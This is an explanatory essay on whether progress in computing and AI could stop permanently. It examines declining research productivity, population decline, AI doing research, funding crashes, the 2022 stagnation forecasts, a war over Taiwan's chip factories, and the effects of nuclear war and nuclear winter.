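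Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of people working on transistor density from research spending, because nobody keeps a direct count. They took the spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment and divided it by the average pay of male graduates, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to judge how much of the spending went on semiconductors. The result depends a good deal on these choices, ranging from an 8-fold rise in their narrowest count for the whole industry to a 26-fold rise in their broadest. Missing some of the early companies would exaggerate the increase, so they included half-forgotten ones such as Fairchild. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, and a count based on Intel alone would have shown a 347-fold rise.

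Research productivity has fallen in crop breeding as well as in chips. Research on more productive corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields of the main American crops kept rising by about 1.5% a year. Research productivity has also fallen across the American economy as a whole, so opening new fields, as people did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors, has not been enough to offset the decline within each field. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the economy's productivity growth has slowed a little, which means research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

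All these figures measure percentage growth, and the economists remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding another 2,300, whereas doubling a large processor in 2014 meant adding several billion. Later researchers each added far more transistors than earlier ones did, but a smaller percentage of the existing number.

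### The growth equation

Whether rising costs can stop progress altogether depends on how new ideas relate to old ones. Economists often describe the relationship with this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*a* × *A*^*f*, with *f* below 1

- *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity it makes possible, such as transistors per chip or output per worker.
- d*A*/d*t* is the amount by which *A* rises in a year.
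- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- *a* describes how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. At 0.75 they produce only about 68% more, because some duplicate each other's work.
- *f* describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Old discoveries help, as computers help chip designers, but researchers also make the easy discoveries first. The value of *f* is the balance of the two.

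Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δL*^*a*/*A*^(1−*f*). If *f* were 1, *A* would drop out, and a fixed number of researchers could keep up the same rate for ever. With *f* below 1, the rate falls as *A* rises unless *L* rises too.

Bloom and colleagues' data imply that *f* is about −2 for the American economy as a whole if *a* is 1. The value for chips is much more favorable. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density rose by 35% a year, which makes 1 − *f* about 0.2 and *f* about 0.8.

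### A constant number of researchers and a shrinking one

Suppose first that the number of researchers never changes. Then *δL*^*a* is constant and, by calculus, *A*^(1−*f*) rises by the same amount every year. With *f* at −2, that quantity is the cube of productivity. If productivity starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, its cube rises by 0.03 a year. After a century the cube is 4 and productivity is 1.59. After a thousand years the cube is 31 and productivity is 3.1. Growth becomes very slow, but productivity eventually reaches any given level.

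Now suppose that the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. The cube of productivity rises by 0.03 in the first year, 0.0297 in the second, 0.0294 in the third, and so on. The sum of these increases approaches 3 but never reaches it, so the cube stays below 4 and productivity stays below 1.59.

| Productivity (today = 1) | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of researchers | 1.6 | 3.1 | no limit |
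| Researchers fall by 1% a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A workforce shrinking by 1% a year will do only as much research, in the whole of the future, as today's workforce would do in a century. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the four who measured research productivity, worked out this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He calls the outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. With a population falling by 1% a year and values of *a* and *f* that fit the American data, income per person ends up 60% to 90% above its present level. Even if ideas were not becoming harder to find (*f* = 1), income would stop rising at about 2.7 times its present level.

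So a shrinking population is a greater threat to progress than a small one. A stable population of 100 million would keep making discoveries indefinitely, but one that started at 8 billion and never stopped shrinking would eventually stop making them.

Computing would grow much more than the economy as a whole before levelling off. If *f* is 0.8 and density initially grows by 35% a year, a research workforce shrinking by 1% a year could still raise the number of transistors on a chip about 33,000-fold. On a flat chip, that would put neighbouring transistors about 0.3 nanometres apart, barely more than the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon. The calculation extrapolates far beyond four decades of data, but it suggests that designers would reach physical limits on density well before they ran short of ideas.

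### How likely is a long decline in population?

A population shrinks in the long run if women have fewer children on average than the replacement rate of about 2.1. More than two-thirds of people already live in countries below that rate, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity as a whole has probably fallen below it as of 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a study of 236 countries since 1950. In 219 of them, the country's own fertility trend is downward, and none of these trends is levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades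 earlier than the United Nations does.

The number of researchers need not fall as soon as the population does. Much of the past growth in research came from a larger share of people working in it, and the United States spends only about 3% of its income on research and development. If the population fell by 1% a year, a tenfold increase in the share of people doing research would make up for about 230 years of decline. But the share cannot pass 100%, so raising it only delays the levelling-off.

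Jones also found that a society could get stuck in this decline. Each extra person brings ideas that benefit everybody, so a government that cares about the future has a reason to encourage births. That reason weakens as growth slows, because the stock of knowledge becomes so large relative to the population that one more person's ideas add almost nothing. In his calibration, a government seeking the best policy for everyone's welfare would choose growth if it acted early enough. Once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to a population that shrinks permanently.

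Jones does not offer this as a forecast. Medicine might end death from old age, or evolution might favour families that want many children. Other models allow more growth. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), for example, productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research has a strong enough effect. AI might also take over the discovery of ideas.

### When AI systems do the research

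In the growth equation, *L* is the number of researchers, who could be people or AI systems. AI researchers would change the result because their number depends on chips and electricity rather than births. Even if a society only replaced its AI systems as they wore out, *L* would stay constant, and progress would be slow but unlimited.

If anything, the number would grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The estimate for AI combines the growth in effective compute for training it (about 10-fold a year) with the growth in compute for running it (about 2.5-fold). Using the same growth equation, with *a* at 0.75 and 1 − *f* at 2.4, the paper calculates that fitting a century of technological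 progress into ten years would take a roughly 600-fold increase in total research effort over the decade, or about one doubling a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development, AI research effort still grows 5-fold a year after it matches the human total, which is more than enough.

This works only if AI can do the whole job. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares research to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Past productivity growth also depended on giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, 87% of American productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

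A single task that only people could do would be enough to bring back the Empty Planet outcome. Suppose AI multiplies every researcher's output by 1,000, but a human still has to choose each project. If the number of humans falls by 1% a year, so does total research. In the example with *f* at −2, productivity would still level off, but at about 14 times its present value instead of 1.6 times.

A shortage of researchers could therefore cause a permanent plateau only under narrow conditions. The population would have to shrink for centuries, and AI would have to remain just short of doing research unaided throughout that time, despite the efforts of a workforce a thousand times better equipped.

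### AI winters and market crashes

Funding can fall much faster than the number of researchers. AI research has been through two long funding slumps, known as AI winters. The first began around 1974. The mathematician James Lighthill had told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not lived up to its promises, and the council stopped funding most of the field. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also cut its AI grants. Funding returned around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The second winter began in 1987, as the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and DARPA cut its spending again. Historians disagree about when it ended, but 1993 is a common date. By these dates, each winter lasted about six years.

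Neither AI winter came close to halting progress. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for blood infections and became a model for the expert systems of the next decade. In 1989, in the middle of the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, using methods that later became central to image recognition. The winters had little effect on hardware. Intel's leading processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985 and 3.1 million in 1993, since demand for personal computers did not depend on AI.

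AI now depends on far more private money than it did then, and investors grew nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. But on 17 November the chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

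The Nasdaq had a much worse crash between March 2000 and October 2002, when it lost 78% of its value, and it took until 2015 to regain its old peak. In the meantime engineers built the smartphone and the modern data centre, and neural networks began to beat every other method of recognising images.

The growth equation helps to explain why. A crash reduces *L*, the number of researchers with jobs, but leaves *A* almost unchanged, because published methods and working chips remain after whoever paid for them goes bankrupt. If 90% of researchers lost their jobs for ten years and then went back to work, the field would have done one year's research in ten and would be nine years behind. If they never went back, progress would slow to about a tenth of its former speed but would not stop.

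A crash could do more than pause progress only if research fell to zero and stayed there. This could conceivably happen where fixed costs are high. Jones notes that in the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, a population can be too small to make research worthwhile, because there are too few customers to repay the cost. An advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion, so chipmaking could have a similar threshold. If demand fell far enough, companies might keep making old designs and never develop new ones. But demand would have to stay below the threshold in every country forever, with no government willing to pay for better military chips. Progress in algorithms would also have to stop, even though a few people with old computers can work on them. A financial crash alone therefore seems unlikely to end progress permanently.

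### The 2022 dispute over stagnation

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, MacAskill and a group of forecasters gave very different probabilities for a slow end to growth. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* warned that stagnation was a serious danger. In its *End Notes*, he considered four possible courses for the rest of the century. He put the chance of stagnation, in which world economic growth slows towards zero, at 35%. He gave 30% to faster-than-exponential growth (perhaps driven by AI), 25% to growth continuing at 2% to 4% a year, and 10% to a catastrophe that kills billions.

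The forecaster Eli Lifland thought the first figure was far too high. He asked four fellow members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, for their own estimates. The five forecasters' combined estimate was 5%, with individual answers from 1% to 10% (Lifland 2022, *My take on What We Owe the Future*).

Most of the gap came from different forecasts about AI. Lifland gave an 80% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2100 if no catastrophe came first. He thought stagnation was possible only in the remaining 20% of cases and gave it a 25% chance in those, which makes 5% overall. He inferred from MacAskill's notes that MacAskill put the chance of transformative AI at about 33%, which implies a 52% chance of stagnation without it.

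The two also disagreed about those remaining worlds. Lifland argued that if growth began to fail, some country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to get more talented researchers, since that could make it a world power. He also doubted that research productivity had fallen as far as measured, because the statistics barely count free services such as search engines. MacAskill had anticipated this objection in the notes, arguing that the statistics missed even more before 1970, when people were getting telephones and running water for the first time, so better measurement would not make the slowdown go away.

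### How long would stagnation last?

MacAskill supported the worry with a calculation. If stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years. Lifland estimated 600 years, with a less than 2% chance that stagnation would last ten thousand years or more.

The unlikely long case contributes 1,000 of the 1,180 years in MacAskill's average. Lifland's average is lower mostly because he gave that case a smaller chance. At 2%, a stagnation of exactly 10,000 years would add only 200 years to the average. Even the longest of these stagnations would eventually end, but the reasons MacAskill and Lifland gave for long and short stagnation are also relevant to whether progress could stop permanently.

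MacAskill accepted that a single country could restart growth at any time, and that in a world of varied and changing societies one of them probably would. But he feared that this variety might disappear. People already largely share a global culture, and if that culture or a world government turned against science, there might be no society left to pursue it. Lifland replied that the world still looks quite varied, and that a uniform culture would have to stay uniform for thousands of years, which he gave a less than 5% chance. Stagnation would make uniformity harder to maintain, because a government would lack advanced technology it might need to enforce it. MacAskill's own notes tend to support Lifland on this point. He wrote that without advanced AI to lock in a set of values, cultures should keep changing over thousands of years until one of them restarts growth.

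MacAskill's second reason was population decline. A small, shrinking world would need many more people before research could pick up again, and a country that set out to raise its birth rate would wait hundreds of years to benefit. Lifland found this more convincing but thought that a few cultures with large families would be enough to reverse the decline. Such cultures could do so if they lasted, since a community of one million that grows by 2% a year reaches a billion in about 350 years. MacAskill answered that secular culture has already drawn some religious groups with high birth rates towards smaller families. As Lifland pointed out, the second reason therefore partly depends on the first, because population keeps falling only if no group resists the trend.

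The third possibility was a series of disasters, each striking before the world had recovered from the last. Lifland considered this the most plausible route to a very long stagnation. Progress would not end slowly in this case, though, and he thought the right response was to prevent the disasters or prepare to rebuild after them.

### What AI progress has done to the 35%

A high estimate for stagnation depends on a good chance that advanced AI will not arrive this century, since the notes to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* state that a world with artificial general intelligence would not be stagnating. The chance that advanced AI will not arrive has shrunk since 2022. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters in 2022 had thought very unlikely, and its progress has sped up since. According to MacAskill's 2025 paper, AI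 will probably match human research effort within two decades.

The 2022 estimate of a 35% chance of stagnation now looks much too high. If the chance of stagnation without transformative AI stays at MacAskill's implied 52%, but the chance of transformative AI by 2100 rises from 33% to 80%, the overall chance of stagnation falls to about 10%. If the chance of transformative AI rises to 90%, the overall chance of stagnation falls to about 5%, the Samotsvety figure.

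In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts disagreed about economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Economic growth could therefore be slow for a while even with highly capable AI, but progress in AI would not have stopped.

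### Why a plateau may not last

If progress did fade out, people would still have nuclear weapons and the knowledge to make biological ones, and every year would carry some risk that these weapons would be used. People would also have to rely on the defences they already had, whereas continued progress might bring better ones, such as faster vaccine development.

Even a small annual risk becomes large over the time a plateau would have to last. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whom MacAskill's notes cite, considered a 2% annual chance of a systemic war, one that engulfs the major powers. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a war is about 24% over 70 years (0.98^70), about 1.8% over 200 years and about 1 in 24,000 over 500 years.

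The calculation assumes the risk never changes, but people on a plateau could reduce it without new technology, by making treaties or dismantling their arsenals. Many systemic wars would also leave enough of the world intact for the plateau to continue. Still, to have a 50% chance of going a thousand years without such a war, people would need to cut the annual risk from 2% to about 0.07% and keep it there.

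A war that ended a plateau might not restart progress. It might instead cause a collapse, or kill everyone and make the halt permanent. If growth resumed before either happened, people would still face the dangers of new technology that stagnation had postponed. MacAskill therefore adds the risk of the stagnant years to those later dangers.

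## War and the loss of chip factories

War could interrupt progress in computing far faster than a shortage of researchers could, because most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war over Taiwan could destroy the chip factories there and leave most of the world intact. A nuclear war between major powers could also destroy the cities, power grids and harvests that engineers and programmers need to live and work.

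### Who makes the most advanced chips

Nvidia, Apple and many other sellers of advanced chips design them but pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. Most of these companies use TSMC. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share at only 62%, based on 2024 factory capacity. The two sources probably define advanced chips differently.

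Other companies can also make advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought "2-nanometre" chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. TSMC's advantage is making advanced chips reliably in enormous numbers. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's share of foundry sales reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with its 3- and 5-nanometre production lines running at full capacity.

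All three companies print their finest patterns with machines from one supplier, ASML, in the Netherlands. The machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about a fourteenth the wavelength of the light used in the previous generation, so they can print much finer lines. ASML ships about 50 a year, according to the unsigned article *Dispersing the Fabs*, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan use most of those in service. If a war destroyed 150 machines, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for three years.

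An AI chip also needs packaging, in which a factory joins the processor to memory and other chips. Even American-made chips depend on Taiwan for this step. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that the first Nvidia AI chip made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

### A war or blockade around Taiwan

In a war, TSMC's factories would probably stop even if no missile hit them. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said that nobody could take control of it by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) quotes this remark and adds that staff might refuse to work for an occupier, or either side might sabotage the equipment. Some of that sabotage might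 be done remotely, since TSMC's EUV machines have a remote self-destruct function, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC*.

Bloomberg Economics modelled a blockade and a war. In the blockade, the world loses Taiwan's chips, and output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%. In the war, the United States fights China, China stops exporting its own chips, and fighting disrupts shipping across East Asia. Output of advanced electronics outside China then falls by 75%, and the world economy is 9.6% smaller after a year. Bloomberg assumed that the fighting would stay in the Asia-Pacific region and that nobody would use nuclear weapons.

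Bloomberg Economics considers a war over Taiwan unlikely for now, because a failed invasion would be a disaster for China's Communist Party, but expects the risk to rise as China's forces grow stronger. Numerical forecasts are older. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, and none occurred. In May 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

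AI itself could become a motive for war. An analysis published by Lawfare suggests that China's leaders might look for ways to slow American AI research if they believed the United States was close to a breakthrough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of the risk of war for a similar reason.

### What the existing chips could still do

If Taiwan's factories closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, estimates that the AI chips sold up to then had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Running at 40% of top speed, that many H100s could repeat the calculations for GPT-4's training in about an hour, and a hundredth of them could do it in about four days.

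The stock has grown since. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the new AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

This rapid growth helps because it keeps most of the stock young. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about two-thirds of its capacity was less than a year old by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. Owners might keep chips longer in a shortage because they would have no better replacements. The leading AI companies also use less than half of the world's AI compute, so governments or markets could shift chips from other work to AI research.

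Suppose half of the chips had failed after three years. If programmers made their algorithms only 1.5 times as efficient each year, about half the slowest published rate, the algorithms would be 3.4 times as efficient by then, and researchers could do about 1.7 times as much as before with the remaining chips. Progress would continue, but much more slowly than now, because AI companies have come to rely on a growing supply of compute and some improvements in algorithms pay off only at larger scales.

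Other industries could run for less time without new chips. Mickle describes a confidential report that the American chip industry commissioned in 2022. It found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, after which their businesses would start to break down.

### How long it would take to replace Taiwan

The rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to build enough capacity to replace Taiwan's foundries, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projects about $2.3 trillion of private investment in chip factories between 2024 and 2032, so $350 billion is less than a year and a half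 of planned spending.

Skill and equipment are harder to buy than buildings. The buildings can go up in three years, but a new factory may take much longer to produce chips with few enough defects, particularly if TSMC's engineers are dead, trapped or unwilling to help. Some industry specialists therefore expect a delay of a decade or more. ASML's limited output of lithography machines would also slow the work.

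Some of the replacement is already under way. The United States made no advanced logic chips in 2022 but could have 28% of the world's capacity by 2032, according to Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association projects rapid expansion in U.S. capacity*. Mickle cites an industry forecast that the country will make only 10% of the world's chips of all kinds in 2030, about the same share as in 2020. The Stimson Center thinks American factories are unlikely to replace Taiwan's production in the foreseeable future, but it is considering a world in which Taiwan keeps producing. American chips cost over 25% more in that world, and customers would pay the extra if Taiwanese chips disappeared.

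A war could also destroy South Korea's chipmakers, which have 28% of the world's chip capacity compared with Taiwan's 22%, according to the analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware. That would leave Intel, with factories in the United States, Ireland and Israel, along with TSMC's plants in Arizona and China's chipmakers. The delay would be longer, but people on several continents would still know how to design and make chips, and ASML could still sell them machines.

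Even a bad war over Taiwan would only pause progress. Governments would have strong economic and military reasons to rebuild, and the rest of the world would have the money and knowledge to do it. Suppose, pessimistically, that the chance of restoring advanced chipmaking was only 50% in each decade after the war. The chance that it was still missing after a century would be about one in a thousand.

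### Blast, fire and loss of power

A nuclear war would hit the countries that would otherwise rebuild. At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report proposes four scenarios for researchers to model: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, an exchange of 400 warheads, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation.

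Each explosion releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat can set fire to materials kilometres away. The shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow some flames out. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air carries smoke high into the atmosphere.

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground can also do damage through an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces an intense burst of radio waves. The burst lasts less than a millionth of a second but can damage electronic equipment across a continent. A slower pulse follows as the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines, much as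 a solar storm does. These currents can overheat the large transformers that power grids depend on.

Both superpowers saw these effects in 1962. In July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and streetlights went out in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometres away. In October, a Soviet test over Kazakhstan damaged a long telephone line and shut down a buried power cable. Nobody knows how much of a modern grid would survive such a pulse. Large transformers normally take a year or more to build, and replacing them would take longer if the factories that make them had also lost power.

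Data centres and chip factories cannot run without power. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and much of that hardware is in the United States. The existing chips that would keep AI research going through a war over Taiwan could therefore lose power in a nuclear war.

### Soot, cooling and famine

The fires would harm countries that no weapon had hit. Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but if soot rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay there for years and block sunlight over the whole planet. The ground then cools, rainfall declines and crops fail. Scientists named this effect *nuclear winter* in the 1980s.

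In 2022, an international team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would be left without food after wars of several sizes. The five smaller cases are wars between India and Pakistan. The largest includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
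|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion, so about a billion people would survive even the largest war. Famine causes most of the deaths in every case. In the smallest war, the harvest of the main crops falls by an average of 7% over the first five years, more than any drop since records began in 1961. It falls by up to half with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes. The climate takes roughly a decade to recover.

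These famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, and that each gives people half of the grain that now feeds livestock and distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible. The results depend heavily on how people behave. After the war with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people received all the livestock grain they can eat, households wasted no food, and the world shared its supplies equally. The modellers did not expect governments to manage that. In the largest war, eliminating household waste would save about 260 million people, but more than 5 billion would still starve.

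The largest case is probably too large for today's arsenals. It uses 4,400 weapons, more than twice the number in the National Academies' largest scenario. The committee also found that some past studies assumed countries would fire all their weapons, when they would more likely fire about half. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 weapons would produce about 68 million tonnes. That falls between the last two rows of the table, and would still be enough to cause a famine that killed billions if trade stopped.

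### The dispute over soot

All of these estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot at that height would cool the planet, but they disagree sharply about how much would get there. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), most scientists at universities and civilian agencies think a nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling, while most scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, think it would not.

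In 2018, a Los Alamos team simulated a war between India and Pakistan fought with 100 small nuclear weapons and concluded that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. University scientists objected that the team had simulated a suburban landscape with too little to burn.

Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. The smoke circled the world and lasted for months. This confirms that soot can rise by itself once it is high enough, but it does not show that a burning city would send enough soot to that height. Even the smallest war in the table involves at least 250 times as much soot as those wildfires did.

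Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their conclusions. If nuclear winter is real, a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering retaliation would still starve, which weakens the case for being able to strike first. Ross was writing for the Arms Control Association, which has its own position, and concedes that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either. We can't determine how high smoke rises from either side's motives.

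The National Academies' committee on the environmental effects of nuclear war ran no models of its own and declined to predict the outcome of any of its four scenarios. It found that fires and their emissions were among the most uncertain steps in estimating those effects. Researchers have poor data on how much flammable material modern cities contain, and models of large urban fires are often inadequate. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

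The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere could determine whether a nuclear war stops progress in computing everywhere. The largest case in the table includes no attacks on Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, so the factories there might survive if there were little soot, though they would lose many customers and suppliers. Their workers would face famine if a lot of soot reached the stratosphere.

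### Where food, industry and universities would survive

The effects would vary greatly by country. With 27 million tonnes of soot, calorie production in China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea would fall by 30% to 86%. In India, Pakistan and Israel, which are closer to the equator, the change in climate would reduce it by less than 10%, although India and Pakistan would also be dealing with the destruction of their cities.

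In the largest war, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia is the clearest exception, because its wheat would do fairly well in a cooler climate and could feed the whole population. New Zealand would also suffer less than most places. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a podcast by Wiblin and Keiran Harris (2021), Rodriguez, who has studied how civilisation might collapse and recover, adds Chile and the Pacific islands, where people could fish. She thinks society might carry on in some regions even if it fell apart on whole continents elsewhere.

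Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people, dozens of universities and many data centres. Programmers there could keep improving AI software for as long as their computers lasted. But neither country makes advanced chips, and Australia imports most of its fuel. Singapore has several chip factories but very little farmland.

Restarting advanced chipmaking would be hard without the rest of the supply chain. An EUV machine contains mirrors from Germany and a light source from California, and the largest scenario includes attacks on both Germany and the United States. Many leading AI researchers are concentrated around San Francisco and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think losing thousands of them could plausibly set the field back by years.

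### How likely is a nuclear war?

Published probabilities refer to very different events, from a single explosion to the end of humanity. The tournament in this table is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Event | Probability | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion that is not a test | 31% | by 2035 | Metaculus, May 2023 |
| Nuclear war kills more than 10 million people | specialists 5%, superforecasters 1% | by 2045 | Forecasting Research Institute survey, 2024 |
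| Nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2% | by 2050 | about 30 tournament participants, October 2022 |
| Nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity | specialists 8%, superforecasters 4% | by 2100 | tournament medians, 2022 |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | specialists 0.55%, superforecasters 0.07% | by 2100 | tournament medians, 2022 |
| Nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% | over 100 years | Ord, 2020 |

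Specialists in the tournament thought a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity was about 15 times as likely as one that killed everyone, and superforecasters thought it was about 50 times as likely.

Rodriguez gives several reasons to expect survivors. A war would leave scattered groups in many places, and the same bad luck would have to strike all of them for humanity to die out. Most of the likely targets are not the best places to grow food after a war. She thinks a single group of about 300 people could be enough to rebuild the species. Violence over food could destroy some groups, but she finds it very hard to believe that it would destroy all of them.

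The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, too recently for any of the forecasts in the table to take it into account. If the two countries now build many more weapons, as Ord expects, a war could be much worse than the forecasters had in mind.

### Why a delay past 2043 is not a permanent halt

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included the risk of war when they estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2043 in a 2023 contest essay. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders at OpenAI. They defined transformative AI as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. Three of the conditions were that no war, pandemic or economic depression "derailed" progress.

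They gave a 40% chance of a severe war by the end of 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI beyond that year, which together make a 30% chance of derailment. Most of that risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and they put the chance of a delay from nuclear war at 7%. They gave pandemics a 10% chance of derailing progress, split equally between natural and engineered ones. They gave depressions a 5% chance, because they expected a 10% chance of one in twenty years and thought half would cause enough delay. Together, war, pandemics and depressions had about a 40% chance of derailing progress.

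In their essay, "derailed" only means delayed past the 2043 deadline. If transformative AI would otherwise have arrived in 2041, a war that delayed it by three years would count as a derailment. They thought that if transformative AI came by 2043, it would most likely come in the last few years before then, so a short delay would often push it past the deadline.

They then repeated the exercise for 2100. Their estimated chance of derailment fell from 30% to 10% for war, from 10% to 5% for pandemics and from 5% to 2% for depressions. The combined figure dropped from about 40% to 16%, even though disasters would have 57 more years to occur. That makes sense only if they expected most derailments to be temporary, because a permanent halt that began before 2043 would count in both calculations. They note that AI research could stop for decades and still succeed by 2100, unless people durably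 lost the ability or the interest to build such AI.

So their estimates imply at most a roughly 16% chance of a permanent halt from these three causes before 2043. The true figure is presumably far lower, because the 16% also includes long delays and disasters after 2043. The comparison is loose, since each set of figures assumes that other conditions for transformative AI have already been met. They also advised anyone who expected such AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially.

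### From the chance of war to the chance of a halt

These forecasts give rough values for the probability of the event and the probability that it halts progress worldwide, which are the first two factors in the three-factor estimate. The second has to be a guess, because nobody has published a forecast of it.

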